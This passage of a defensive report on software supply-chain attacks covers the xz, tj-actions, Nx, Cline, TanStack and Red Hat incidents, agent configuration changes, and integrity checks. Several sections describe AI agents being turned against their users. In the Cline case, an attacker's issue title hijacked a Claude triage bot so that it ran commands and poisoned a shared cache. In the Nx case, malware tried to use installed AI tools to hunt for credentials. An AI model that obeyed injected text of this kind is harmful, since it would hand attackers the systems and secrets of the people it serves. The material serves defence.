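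A related problem arises in projects that were safe when the developer trusted them. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how someone with access to a trusted repository can later change its agent configuration. The next time a colleague downloads the latest files and starts Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, the changed command runs without a new question. Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and none accepted it as a vulnerability:

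- **Anthropic** closed the report as informative. It argued that trusting a project includes its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes through code review.
- **OpenAI** also closed it as informational. It replied that the user had already trusted the repository, and that repeated questions could make people approve without reading.
- **Google** marked it as intended behaviour that it wouldn't fix.

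OpenAI's worry about repeated questions is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how often they would appear. Mindgard argues that most developers would almost never see one, because tool-server settings rarely change once a project is running. It gives no measurements, but other products already ask for confirmation. Microsoft's editor VS Code does so when someone adds a tool server to a project or changes the server's configuration. In 2025, the security company Check Point showed a similar flaw in Cursor, whose editor recorded a server's name but not the command behind it, and Cursor released a fix within 13 days.

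Mindgard proposes that agents store a fingerprint of each configuration file that can run commands. Whenever a file no longer matches its fingerprint, the agent would show the user what changed and who changed it. This would help when a trusted project later becomes malicious, but not when a project was malicious from the start. In that case, the developer needs a first prompt that lists the commands about to run.

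A company using Claude Code can protect itself before either change is made. An administrator can install settings that override those in any project and allow only named tool servers. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that he hasn't often seen companies do this. The booking company could also require a person to approve any pull request that changes agent configuration, and open unfamiliar projects only in a sandbox that contains no keys.

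## Changes to build files and automated workflows

A project's build files and workflows can also start programs on the machine that builds and publishes it. Malicious code in the booking service's source runs once someone deploys the service, and a reviewer can find it there. If an attacker instead adds one line to the build script, that line runs on a machine that holds the deployment key. It can download more code, which won't appear in the diff, and alter the finished program without changing the source that reviewers approved.

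### A one-word change

This extract comes from a workflow that releases the booking service. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one.

```diff
  steps:
-   - run: npm ci
+   - run: npm install
    - run: npm run build
    - run: ./deploy.sh
```

`npm ci` and `npm install` both install the packages the service needs. `npm ci` installs exactly the versions in the lockfile, and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies. If they don't match, `npm install` chooses versions that fit the list and writes a new lockfile on the build machine, where nobody reviews it. A developer might innocently switch from `npm ci` to `npm install` because releases kept failing. As long as the lockfile matches the list, both commands install the same versions.

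The diff doesn't tell a reviewer enough to approve the change. The reviewer would have to ask:

- Why was `npm ci` failing, and would correcting the lockfile solve the problem?
- Does the dependency list accept a range of versions, so that a release could include one nobody has examined?
- Can the packages' install scripts read the deployment key, or does only the last step receive it?

The answers are in other files and in the code host's settings. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?* describes this as a general difficulty, because build changes often have effects well beyond the files a developer edits.

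### How often reviewers discuss build files

Reviewers comment on build files about half as often as on program code. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) studied 502,931 changes from Qt and Eclipse, two large open-source communities. It counted the changed files that received at least one comment from someone other than the change's author, excluding bots.

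When a change included both build files and program files, reviewers commented on 7.18% of the build files and 14.18% of the program files. When a change included only build files, they commented on 5.87% of them. For changes with only program files, the paper reports 16.61%, but its counts of 56,775 files with comments and 436,846 without give 11.5%. Its comparison of the odds also fits the lower figure.

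A reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it, and some build changes are too simple to need discussion. Reviewers pointed out a defect in 29.6% of their comments on build files, compared with 14% for program code in an earlier study. Reviewers may comment on a build file only when it looks broken, and a malicious change may not look broken. Nejati and colleagues sorted 500 comments into 14 kinds of issue, such as versions, file locations and coding style, but none was security.

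They also interviewed nine developers, who all mentioned running the build as the way to test a build change. That test won't catch an attacker who makes sure the build succeeds. Eight said a small group of build specialists reviews the significant changes, while other developers rarely take part. At the booking company, that group might be one employee.

The data ends in March 2022 and covers three build systems for Java and C++, so it doesn't include workflow files or npm install scripts. Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh note in a 2024 follow-up, *Understanding the Implications of Changes to Build Systems*, that automated quality checks rarely cover build files, which leaves more of the work to reviewers. These studies measure reviewers' attention, so they can't give a detection rate. SEVRA-Bench can't either, because its changes were only described as build maintenance.

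Four real attacks give a better idea of what existing checks miss.

### xz: a build file missing from the repository

The person using the name Jia Tan had a trusted maintainer's access by the time of the xz attack. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the project by December 2022 and made a first release in March 2023. The two releases with the backdoor, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, followed in early 2024.

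The attacker hid most of the backdoor's code in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was in a build file, build-to-host.m4, which the attacker put only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download and build. Lasse Collin, xz's original maintainer, confirms on the project's site, Tukaani (2024), that the repository never contained this line and that the test files are harmless without it.

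Someone who read every line of source code in the repository would therefore have missed the trigger. An extra build file in the archive wasn't suspicious, because projects like xz generate several such files when they prepare a release. Jia Tan had made and signed the archives, so their signatures were valid.

The altered file changed the build only under certain conditions, including when someone was building a Debian or RPM package. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests that the attacker added the packaging condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

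Freund found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. He measured failed logins at about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory, and other people had run into such errors with version 5.6.0. The errors were a real warning, but the attacker was in a position to explain them away, and discussed "fixes" for them on mailing lists and changed the code in 5.6.1.

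Freund says he isn't a security researcher, and he caught the backdoor while most distributions had it only in pre-release versions. It would be unwise to count on another discovery like this.

Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and published his notes on the Tukaani website. He found another act of sabotage, this one in the public repository. A stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file made the build's check for Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do, fail, so xz was built without that protection. Collin also writes that he had never reviewed the .github directory, where GitHub projects keep their workflows, and that he left it out of this review too.

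### tj-actions: version labels that moved

The attack on tj-actions reached its victims without changing their repositories. An action is a ready-made step that a workflow can call by name. More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a pull request changes. Most workflows request an action by its tag, a version label that whoever controls the action's repository can move to different code.

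On 14 March 2025 an attacker added a malicious commit to the action, titled as routine lockfile maintenance. According to Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, the attacker then pointed all 361 existing tags at that commit. Workflows that had requested version 35 or 44 for months now ran the same malicious code. It searched the build machine's memory for passwords and keys and printed them in the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

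Users had no pull request to review, because the line in their workflow files had not changed. How the attacker got into the project is less clear. Legit Security (2025) reports that the maintainers suspected a personal access token, a kind of password that programs use. It also dates the start of the compromise to 12 March, two days earlier than Esler does.

StepSecurity, which sells a tool for monitoring build machines, discovered the attack when the tool flagged an unexpected address in a workflow's network traffic. Sharma (2025) published the finding in *Harden-Runner detection* on the day that Esler gives for the malicious commit. The article promotes the product, but the Ecosyste.ms (2025) copy of the security advisory also credits StepSecurity's traffic alert. The malicious code contacted the flagged address to download the program that searched the memory. The stolen secrets went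 into the log, so an alarm triggered only by data leaving the machine could have missed the theft.

### Nx: a check on pull request titles

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 6 million installs a week. On 21 August 2025 its team merged a workflow that checked the format of pull request titles. The workflow inserted each title into a command without making it safe, so a command hidden in a title would run. Its trigger also gave it the main project's permissions, even when a stranger had opened the pull request.

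According to the maintainers' advisory, which the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL (2025) republishes, someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the merge. The team noticed the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. But the trigger used the workflow from whichever branch a pull request targeted, and old branches still had the flawed version.

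On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request against one of those old branches. Its title contained commands that obtained a token with permission to write to the repository. The attacker used that token to start the project's publishing workflow on a branch with an altered script, which sent out the npm publishing token. The first malicious packages appeared on npm two days later. They searched users' machines for passwords and keys, and tried to use AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, in the search.

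The attack got past several checks. Strumpflohner (2025) writes in *S1ngularity* that every pull request needed approval from the owners of the affected files, so the flawed workflow had presumably received it. After removing the workflow, the team turned on an automated code scanner, which reported no critical problems. The rules protecting the main branch worked, but the attacker didn't need to change that branch. Maintainers needed two-factor authentication to log in to their accounts, but not to publish with a token.

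The advisory's timeline suggests that users detected the attack, although Strumpflohner says the team detected it because the packages lacked npm's provenance records. Someone posted a GitHub issue at 8:30 pm, two hours after the first malicious release, and a team member saw it at 9:58 pm. The team then learned from the missing provenance that the packages hadn't come through its normal release process. npm removed the main package at 10:44 pm, but malicious versions of two others stayed up until the next morning.

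Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Its extension for the VS Code editor downloaded the latest version of the package just to check the version number, and this ran the malicious install script. The advisory lists AI agents among the other ways a package can be installed without the user asking for it. In a second phase of the attack, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 5,500 private repositories public, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025).

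GitHub Security Lab (2025) found the flawed workflow still present on two old Nx branches after the main branch was fixed. By then Nx required two-factor approval to publish, which limited what an attacker could do.

### Cline: a bot that sorted bug reports

The attack on Cline, a coding agent, began with another agent, Claude. In December 2025 the company behind Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the build machine. A stranger could therefore write an issue title that made Claude run the stranger's commands.

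The bot had read-only access to the repository and couldn't publish anything, but it shared a cache with the workflow that built Cline's nightly test releases. A cache stores downloaded packages so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. Willison (2026) explains in *6th March 2026* that both workflows stored their packages under the same cache name. An attacker who controlled the bot could replace the stored packages, and the release workflow would run them with access to its publishing credentials.

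Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that the registries gave these credentials, which were for nightly releases, the same power as the ones for ordinary releases. Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The page the team checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

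On 17 February someone used it to publish cline 2.3.0. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, compared the release with the previous one and found that the program was identical, byte for byte. The only changes were a new version number and one added line, an install script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the harm was small, but the same line could have installed anything. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Rizwan doesn't say who noticed the unauthorised release.

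Cline had restricted what the bot could change in the repository but had not stopped it from leaving things behind for other workflows. Rizwan compares this set-up to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands. By contrast, an attacker could reach nothing important through Datadog's issue-sorting workflow. Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows.

### Which controls would have stopped the attacks

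The verdicts in this table are inferences from the published accounts, not test results.

| Control | xz | tj-actions | Nx | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required owners for build files | No | No | No, already in place | Possibly |
| Actions fixed to a commit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Minimal workflow permissions | No | Less damage | Probably | No, already read-only |
| Untrusted jobs kept apart from publishing | No | Less damage | Yes | Yes |
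| Alerts on unexpected network traffic | No | Yes, as an alarm | Possibly | Possibly |

None of the five would have stopped xz, because a trusted maintainer made the release and the build needed nothing from the network. Comparing the release archive with one made independently from the repository would have been more likely to expose the extra line.

GitHub can block a merge until a named owner has approved changes to particular files. In the xz attack, Jia Tan was a maintainer and would probably have been one of those owners. If xz had required Collin's approval for every build change, he might have spotted the stray full stop, but he wouldn't have seen the file that existed only in the archives. In the tj-actions attack, the victims' files didn't change, so their owners had nothing to approve.

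The Nx case shows that approval alone isn't enough. The owner also needs to ask what a stranger could make the workflow do, and a careful answer would have exposed the flaws at both Nx and Cline. The rule takes little effort to follow, so the booking company should adopt it.

**Actions pinned to a commit.** A workflow can pin an action to a commit hash instead of requesting it by tag. This would have protected every tj-actions user who had already pinned the action to an earlier commit, because moving the tags would not have changed the code they ran. The Eclipse Foundation's *Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* (2025) recommends pinning to the foundation's projects and notes that automated tools can propose updates to the hashes. As with a pinned skill, someone has to read each new version before accepting it. A pinned action may also call other actions by tag, and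 those tags can still be moved.

**Minimal permissions** would probably have stopped the attack on Nx. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones, and Nx still had the old setting. With a read-only token, the attacker couldn't have created the branch or started the publishing workflow in the same way. But Cline's bot already had read-only access to the code, and the attacker got around that by using the cache.

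In the tj-actions attack, the malicious code could steal only the secrets available to the job it ran in. Little was at risk in a workflow with a read-only token and no other secrets, but a workflow that also published packages could have lost its publishing credentials.

**Separating other jobs from publishing** would have stopped the attacks on both Nx and Cline, if the separation had covered everything the jobs shared. Cline's jobs shared a cache, which the company has since removed from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. At Nx, the jobs were connected because one workflow could start another. A publishing job should run only from a protected branch, and its credentials should be unavailable until a person approves the release.

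Nx and Cline have also stopped storing long-lived npm tokens, the kind that both attackers stole. npm now accepts their releases from an approved workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential. This change alone might not have stopped the Nx attacker, who could run the publishing workflow with an altered script, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. That person should check which commit the release came from before approving it.

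**Network alerts** caught the tj-actions attack. They might also have caught the theft at Nx, where the publishing workflow sent the npm token to an unfamiliar address two days before the malicious release. An alert would have given the team time to cancel the token. At Cline, an alert might have flagged the token theft, depending on how the token left the build machine, but it couldn't have flagged the malicious release, because the thief published it directly to npm.

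A job that publishes should block connections to unknown addresses, because alerts can come too late. The list of permitted addresses has to be narrow, because a rule that trusted everything run by GitHub would have allowed the tj-actions code to download its program from GitHub's service for sharing text snippets. The company should also set these rules outside the workflow file, so that an attacker who can edit the workflow can't remove the monitoring in the same change.

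## Hashes, signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Even if the booking company keeps its own workflows safe, it needs to know whether the files it downloads are the ones their publishers meant to release. Seven kinds of integrity check can help. They compare different things and depend on different people, so one check can catch an attack that the other six miss.

### What each check compares

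A lockfile stores the hash of the file the company first downloaded, and the package manager checks later downloads against it. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. To pass the check, an attacker would have to construct a second file with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-512, the function npm normally uses. The check doesn't protect the first download, when the company has to trust whatever the registry is serving.

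A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the code was made from that file with that private key. The company needs the right public key, and it has to trust the publisher to keep the private key secret and sign only good files. The npm registry signs the name, version and hash of every release with its own key. This exposes a file altered after it left the registry, but not a malicious release uploaded with stolen credentials, because the registry signs that too.

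Signed provenance connects the file to its source. SLSA defines what the provenance record must contain, and the in-toto framework supplies the format, which pairs a file's hash with a statement about that file. A project can also use in-toto to sign a plan of its whole release process, then check that the files leaving one step are the same ones that enter the next. Most projects sign provenance through Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and signs the record. Anyone relying on the record trusts the build service to describe the build correctly and Sigstore to check identities properly.

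Sigstore adds each signature to a public log. The log combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes. Nobody can quietly remove an entry, because that would change the final hash. An entry doesn't show that a release is legitimate, so somebody has to watch the log for releases that the maintainers didn't make. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that Google keeps a similar public ledger for its Android apps, which records what it intended to distribute.

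Comparing the repository with the artifact means unpacking the download and checking each file against the source code. This removes the need to trust the registry, but the company still has to trust the repository. The comparison works well for files that go into the package unchanged, but badly for compiled or compressed code, which looks nothing like its source.

An independent rebuild on a second machine can reveal tampering during the build. If the two artifacts match, an attacker could have altered the build only by compromising both machines in the same way, or a tool that both use.

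File monitoring starts after installation. The company records the hashes of its approved files, and a program raises an alarm when a file changes. The company has to trust the program, the list of hashes, and everyone who can update that list.

### One package through all seven

Suppose the booking company's agent updates the date package from version 2.4.0 to 2.4.1. npm downloads the new archive and writes its hash, 9f3a…, into the lockfile. Later installations must match that hash. The registry's signature, which covers the package name, version and hash, is valid.

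The company then compares the provenance record with what it expects:

| Field | What the company expects | Record for 2.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | 9f3a…, computed from the download | 9f3a… |
| Repository name | The date package's repository | Same |
| Repository's permanent number | 48213377 | 48213377 |
| Branch or tag | v2.4.1 | v2.4.1 |
| Commit | 4be1…, the commit with that tag | 4be1… |
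| Workflow file | release.yml | release.yml |
| Build service | A machine hosted by GitHub | Same |

The expected values have to come from outside the record, such as from the previous release or the project's documentation. A company that checks only whether a valid record exists does only the check in the first row.

The public log contains the same record. The maintainers receive an alert for each new entry and recognise this release as theirs. The company then compares the archive with commit 4be1…. Eleven of its twelve files match the source. The build generated the twelfth, a compressed copy of the program, so an engineer rebuilds the package on another machine with the same version of the build tools. The new archive also has the hash 9f3a…. Finally, the file monitor adds the installed files to its approved list.

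Version 2.4.1 has passed every check, so the company has good evidence that it was built from commit 4be1… in the usual way, but nobody at the company has read the commit.

### Which attacks the checks catch

The table applies to a company that already uses the package, performs each check in full and can reproduce the build. A "stolen publishing credential" is a stolen credential for the registry, and an "altered archive" is a file that someone changed after its publisher released it.

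| Attack | Lockfile hash | Publisher's signature | Provenance | Public log | Repository comparison | Independent rebuild | File monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious change accepted in review | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stolen publishing credential | No | Maybe | Yes | No | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Compromised build machine | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
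| Moved version label | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Altered archive | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Malicious maintainer | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | No |

A malicious change that reviewers accept becomes part of the official source, so it passes every integrity check. For example, if reviewers accepted password-stealing code in a date package, the log would show a normal release and a rebuild would produce the same file.

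A thief with a stolen registry credential can upload a new version, and the company's lockfile has no earlier hash for that version. A signature helps only if the publisher signs with a separate key that the thief lacks and users require a signature. A strict provenance check rejects the upload because it has either no provenance or a record from the wrong repository. If it has no provenance, the log contains nothing for the maintainers to notice. A rebuild from the real source produces a file that differs from the upload. The monitor raises no alert because the company chose to update.

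On a compromised build machine, the attacker changes the program before anyone computes its hash or signs it, so the hash and signature match the altered program. The provenance matches too, since the machine did build the expected commit. The log helps only if the attacker triggers an extra release, which an attentive maintainer might question. Rebuilding on a clean machine exposes the change. Monitoring can help if it runs on the build machine and detects altered source files or tools.

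Moving a version label can redirect users without altering any file. Someone who controls npm's "latest" label, for example, could send new users to an old version with a known flaw. That version has a valid signature, accurate provenance and matching source code, and moving the label adds nothing to the log. A lockfile stops the attack because it specifies an exact version, just as pinning to a commit protected some tj-actions users. File monitoring raises an alarm only if the move changes files on a machine where nobody planned an update.

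The permission to move labels can be easy to overlook. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces tokens that can't publish a release without human approval but can still move labels. Since 30 September, maintainers have been able to let an approved workflow move labels with a short-lived credential, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). This permission is off by default, and enabling it removes one reason to keep a long-lived token.

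An altered archive no longer matches the hash its publisher signed, the hashes in its provenance and the log, or a rebuild. The lockfile catches the alteration if the company recorded the hash beforehand, and the file monitor catches it if the altered archive replaces an approved file.

A malicious maintainer can sign anything, and the log will show a release by the right person. The release also passes the monitor and lockfile checks as an update. If the malicious code is in the repository, every check passes, as with a malicious change that reviewers accept. If the code is only in the release archive, as with the trigger in xz, a rebuild from the repository can reveal it. Requiring provenance also helps in that case, because the maintainer must build the archive through a workflow instead of uploading one made on their own computer.

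Repository comparison gets "maybe" four times because it exposes altered source files and unexplained extra ones but can miss code hidden in a file that the build generates.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on an altered build

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks, is the standard example of a compromised build machine. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attackers' program waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the finished program and sent it out as a normal update, which about 18,000 customers downloaded.

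The signature was genuine, so checking it falsely reassured customers. Provenance would have listed the right repository and commit. A file monitor that scanned the source files once a day would have found the originals in place, and only continuous monitoring could have caught the swap.

Customers couldn't rebuild the program because its source wasn't public. SolarWinds could have rebuilt it on a separate machine, and if the build was reproducible, the altered code should have shown up as a difference between the two builds. This reasoning supports the table's "yes" for rebuilds, but it is untested because no one ran the comparison in time.

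### dYdX: clean source and malicious packages

In January 2026, someone published four malicious versions of an npm package and one of a PyPI package, both for working with the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX. The Hacker News reports that the attacker used legitimate publishing credentials, probably from a compromised developer account, although nobody had confirmed how the attacker got them. Both packages stole wallet credentials, and the PyPI one also let the attacker run commands remotely.

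dYdX said that the copies in its GitHub repository didn't contain the malware. A reviewer who read only the repository would therefore have approved clean code that users never received. The attacker had put the malicious code in core files such as account.py, where it ran during normal use. Those are source files, so a comparison with the repository should have exposed the change in the Python package.

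The two "yes" entries for a stolen credential look right in this case. A rebuild would have produced a clean package, and a rule requiring provenance from dYdX's own workflow would have blocked an upload made with a stolen token. A lockfile would have protected existing users until they updated.

### The agent-framework releases

In November 2026, the same kind of attack hit agent-framework, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month on PyPI. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and version 1.26.2 came 33 minutes later. Both stole credentials whenever Python started, even if the user never ran the framework.

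TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. It estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded about 150 times, based on the package's usual traffic. Its figure of 287 downloads an hour gives closer to 190 over those 39 minutes, though some of those downloads would have been of older versions.

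The second release shows that quarantining a file doesn't remove the attacker's access. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone got into an account with permission to publish. It also reports that version 1.26.2 came from the project's official account. That suggests a stolen publishing credential, but a compromised workflow could also explain it.

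The source code could help decide between the two, but Microsoft made the repository private while it investigated. It was still private at the end of November, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, so outsiders couldn't compare the releases with the current source. Public reports don't establish whether either release had provenance or what it showed, so the case can't confirm the table's provenance entry.

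Users could still compare each release with version 1.26.0, the last clean one. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that both malicious versions relied on the genuine core package, so the framework kept working. In 1.26.2, the attacker restored Microsoft's original code and put the startup command in a new file. A list of added files would have shown this change immediately, even though users would have found nothing wrong in the files they already knew.

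A company whose lockfile specified 1.26.0 was safe, but one that asked for "1.26 or later" could have received the stealer on a fresh build machine. The second release also tried to obtain the identity tokens that GitHub issues to workflows. If it succeeded on a machine that publishes other packages, the attacker could have used the tokens to release malicious versions of those packages. StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued a token.

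### Malicious releases with accurate provenance

Those identity tokens are part of Trusted Publishing, which Nx and Cline adopted in place of stored npm tokens. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed token, and the registry exchanges the token for a credential that expires within minutes. npm then creates a provenance record automatically.

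Several malicious npm releases in 2026 had valid provenance. The best-documented case is the attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. SLSA (2026) confirms that their provenance was valid and accurately listed TanStack's repository, main branch and normal release workflow.

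The attack combined flaws like those at Nx and Cline. A stranger's pull request ran with the main project's permissions and put altered packages in a shared cache. The release workflow loaded them, and the attacker's code took the workflow's identity token from memory and published directly to npm. Every row in the company's comparison table for the date package would have matched.

Some reports said that the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees. Level 3 requires a build service that prevents a build from altering another's cache or accessing the service's signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. The project argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the cache attack. That seems correct, although the project is defending its own specification and accepts that the unsafe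 pull request workflow falls outside the specification's scope. GitHub has since made the shared cache read-only for workflows that strangers can trigger.

Other checks could have caught the TanStack releases. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that each archive contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes that was not in the package's list of contents. Comparing the archives with the repository should have revealed it. Both workflow runs that published the packages also ended in failure, and SLSA points out that an alert for releases from failed runs would have flagged these releases within minutes.

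Red Hat had a similar incident three weeks later, but this time the provenance contained a visible clue. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that malware in an editor extension compromised a developer's GitHub account, which the attacker used to publish malicious versions of 32 packages. The rules protecting the main branch stayed in force, but the attacker created temporary branches instead and added a workflow with the same file name as the real one.

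npm accepted the releases because it checks the repository and the workflow's file name but ignores the branch, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). A maintainer can restrict the branch by adding a protected environment on GitHub, but this is optional, and BoostSecurity infers from the attacker's success that the project hadn't done it. For one package, the provenance listed a branch called oidc-61fff775 that existed for about a second. The "branch or tag" row would have failed for anyone who checked it. The record is still in Sigstore's public log, although npm has removed the package.

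In two other attacks, the malicious code also came from the correct branch. On 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week, and put malicious code directly on the main branch. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the releases had valid provenance and that the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

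The other attack affected dforge-mcp, a tool server for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how an attacker with the maintainer's access changed the release workflow on 9 September and published a malicious version with valid provenance. That version was the latest for just over 35 minutes. The malicious code ran when someone started the server, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it.

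keyv and dforge-mcp would probably have passed a repository comparison as well, because the attackers had altered the source itself. Catching such a change requires a person or a tool to read the new code. An attack through a stolen GitHub account can therefore be as hard to detect as one by a malicious maintainer, and much harder than one through a stolen registry password.

This distinction also helps to settle a disagreement about the attack on axios. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* calls Trusted Publishing the most effective defence against such attacks. Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js newsletter, argues that provenance would have confirmed the axios release as coming from the real maintainer, whose logged-in session the attacker had taken over. Commit is right if the attacker can only log in to npm and npm refuses releases from outside the workflow,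 but the newsletter is right if the attacker can also change the code on GitHub and start the release workflow.

One remedy is to require approval before a release is published, as Nx now does. In May 2026, npm introduced this as staged publishing. BoostSecurity believes it would have stopped the automated attack on Red Hat's packages. It would also have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to question the 84 new versions before they were published. But maintainers have to turn it on, and a malicious maintainer can approve the release.

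### The Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted Publishing had a separate flaw that let someone publish another person's package without stealing anything. Researchers at Bloom Security reported it to GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June 2026. GitHub told Help Net Security that it had validated the report and released fixes (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026).

npm identified an approved repository by name alone. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and create a workflow with the expected file name. npm would then accept releases from the stranger. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check it.

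Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. It counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. That averages only several hundred each, but any of them could be part of a larger program. GitHub already blocks the reuse of some popular names, but Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim.

A release made this way had valid provenance from the attacker's repository. If the booking company had recorded the old repository name and compared only names, the release would have passed the check. The repository's permanent number would have been different, so it's worth a separate row in the comparison.

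GitHub announced its fix on 2 October, almost four months after the report. An unused configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether this also applies to configurations that had published before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

AI agents give such a release more chances to reach a company. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The figures come from a company that sells protection, and an exposed package isn't necessarily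 malicious.

### How many projects and users take part

There is little data on adoption. Commit looked at the 27 most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half didn't use Trusted Publishing, but this sample is too small and unusual to represent a registry with millions of packages. Commit also detects Trusted Publishing by looking for provenance. A project can produce provenance while still publishing with a stored token, so Commit may have slightly overcounted the packages that use Trusted Publishing.

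Some projects can't easily adopt it because, as Datadog Security Labs notes, the maintainer's build service has to support it. For npm, Datadog's guide lists only services run by GitHub and GitLab, but npm added a third, CircleCI, in April 2026. A maintainer who builds releases on a laptop would first have to move the builds to one of these services.

Even fewer people may check the results. An ordinary npm installation compares hashes but doesn't require provenance. Users have to run `npm audit signatures` separately, and there seems to be no published figure for how often they do. The command also checks packages after they are installed, and it would have passed the malicious version of dforge-mcp. To catch the Red Hat releases, users would also have needed a rule about which branches are acceptable.

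The booking company could automate part of this. For each direct dependency, it could store the expected repository number, branch pattern and workflow file, and refuse any update that doesn't match. It could also refuse a release without provenance if the previous release had it. That rule takes little effort and would catch many uploads made with stolen registry tokens, but it will sometimes block a legitimate release that a maintainer published manually after the workflow failed.

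### Why rebuilds differ when nobody has tampered with them

Rebuild results vary widely between software collections. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from Nix, a collection designed to control every input to a build. Over 99% built successfully, but only 69% to 91% were identical to the originals, with higher rates in newer snapshots. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six registries, including npm and PyPI. The share of reproducible packages ranged from almost none in some registries to all in others. Changes to settings and build tools could bring all six to high rates.

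Most obstacles to reproducible builds are mundane. A build may write the current date, the machine's name or a folder path into the program. In the Nix study, dates accounted for about 15% of the mismatches. Two machines may also add files to an archive in different orders or use slightly different compilers. Projects can fix many of these problems by setting a standard date, sorting the files and recording exactly which tools they used. npm already gives every file in an archive the same date in 1985.

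These harmless differences make it hard to tell whether a mismatch indicates an attack. Suppose one release in 10,000 comes from a compromised build and a rebuild always reveals it. If 9% of uncompromised releases also fail to match, 10,000 releases will produce about 901 mismatches, of which one comes from a compromised build. If only 0.1% fail to match, there will be about 11 mismatches, again with one from a compromised build. A security team can investigate 11 mismatches properly, but after a few hundred harmless ones it will probably start to close them without reading them.

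The booking company depends on about 80 packages. At a 9% mismatch rate, about seven of them would differ in every full rebuild, even without an attack.

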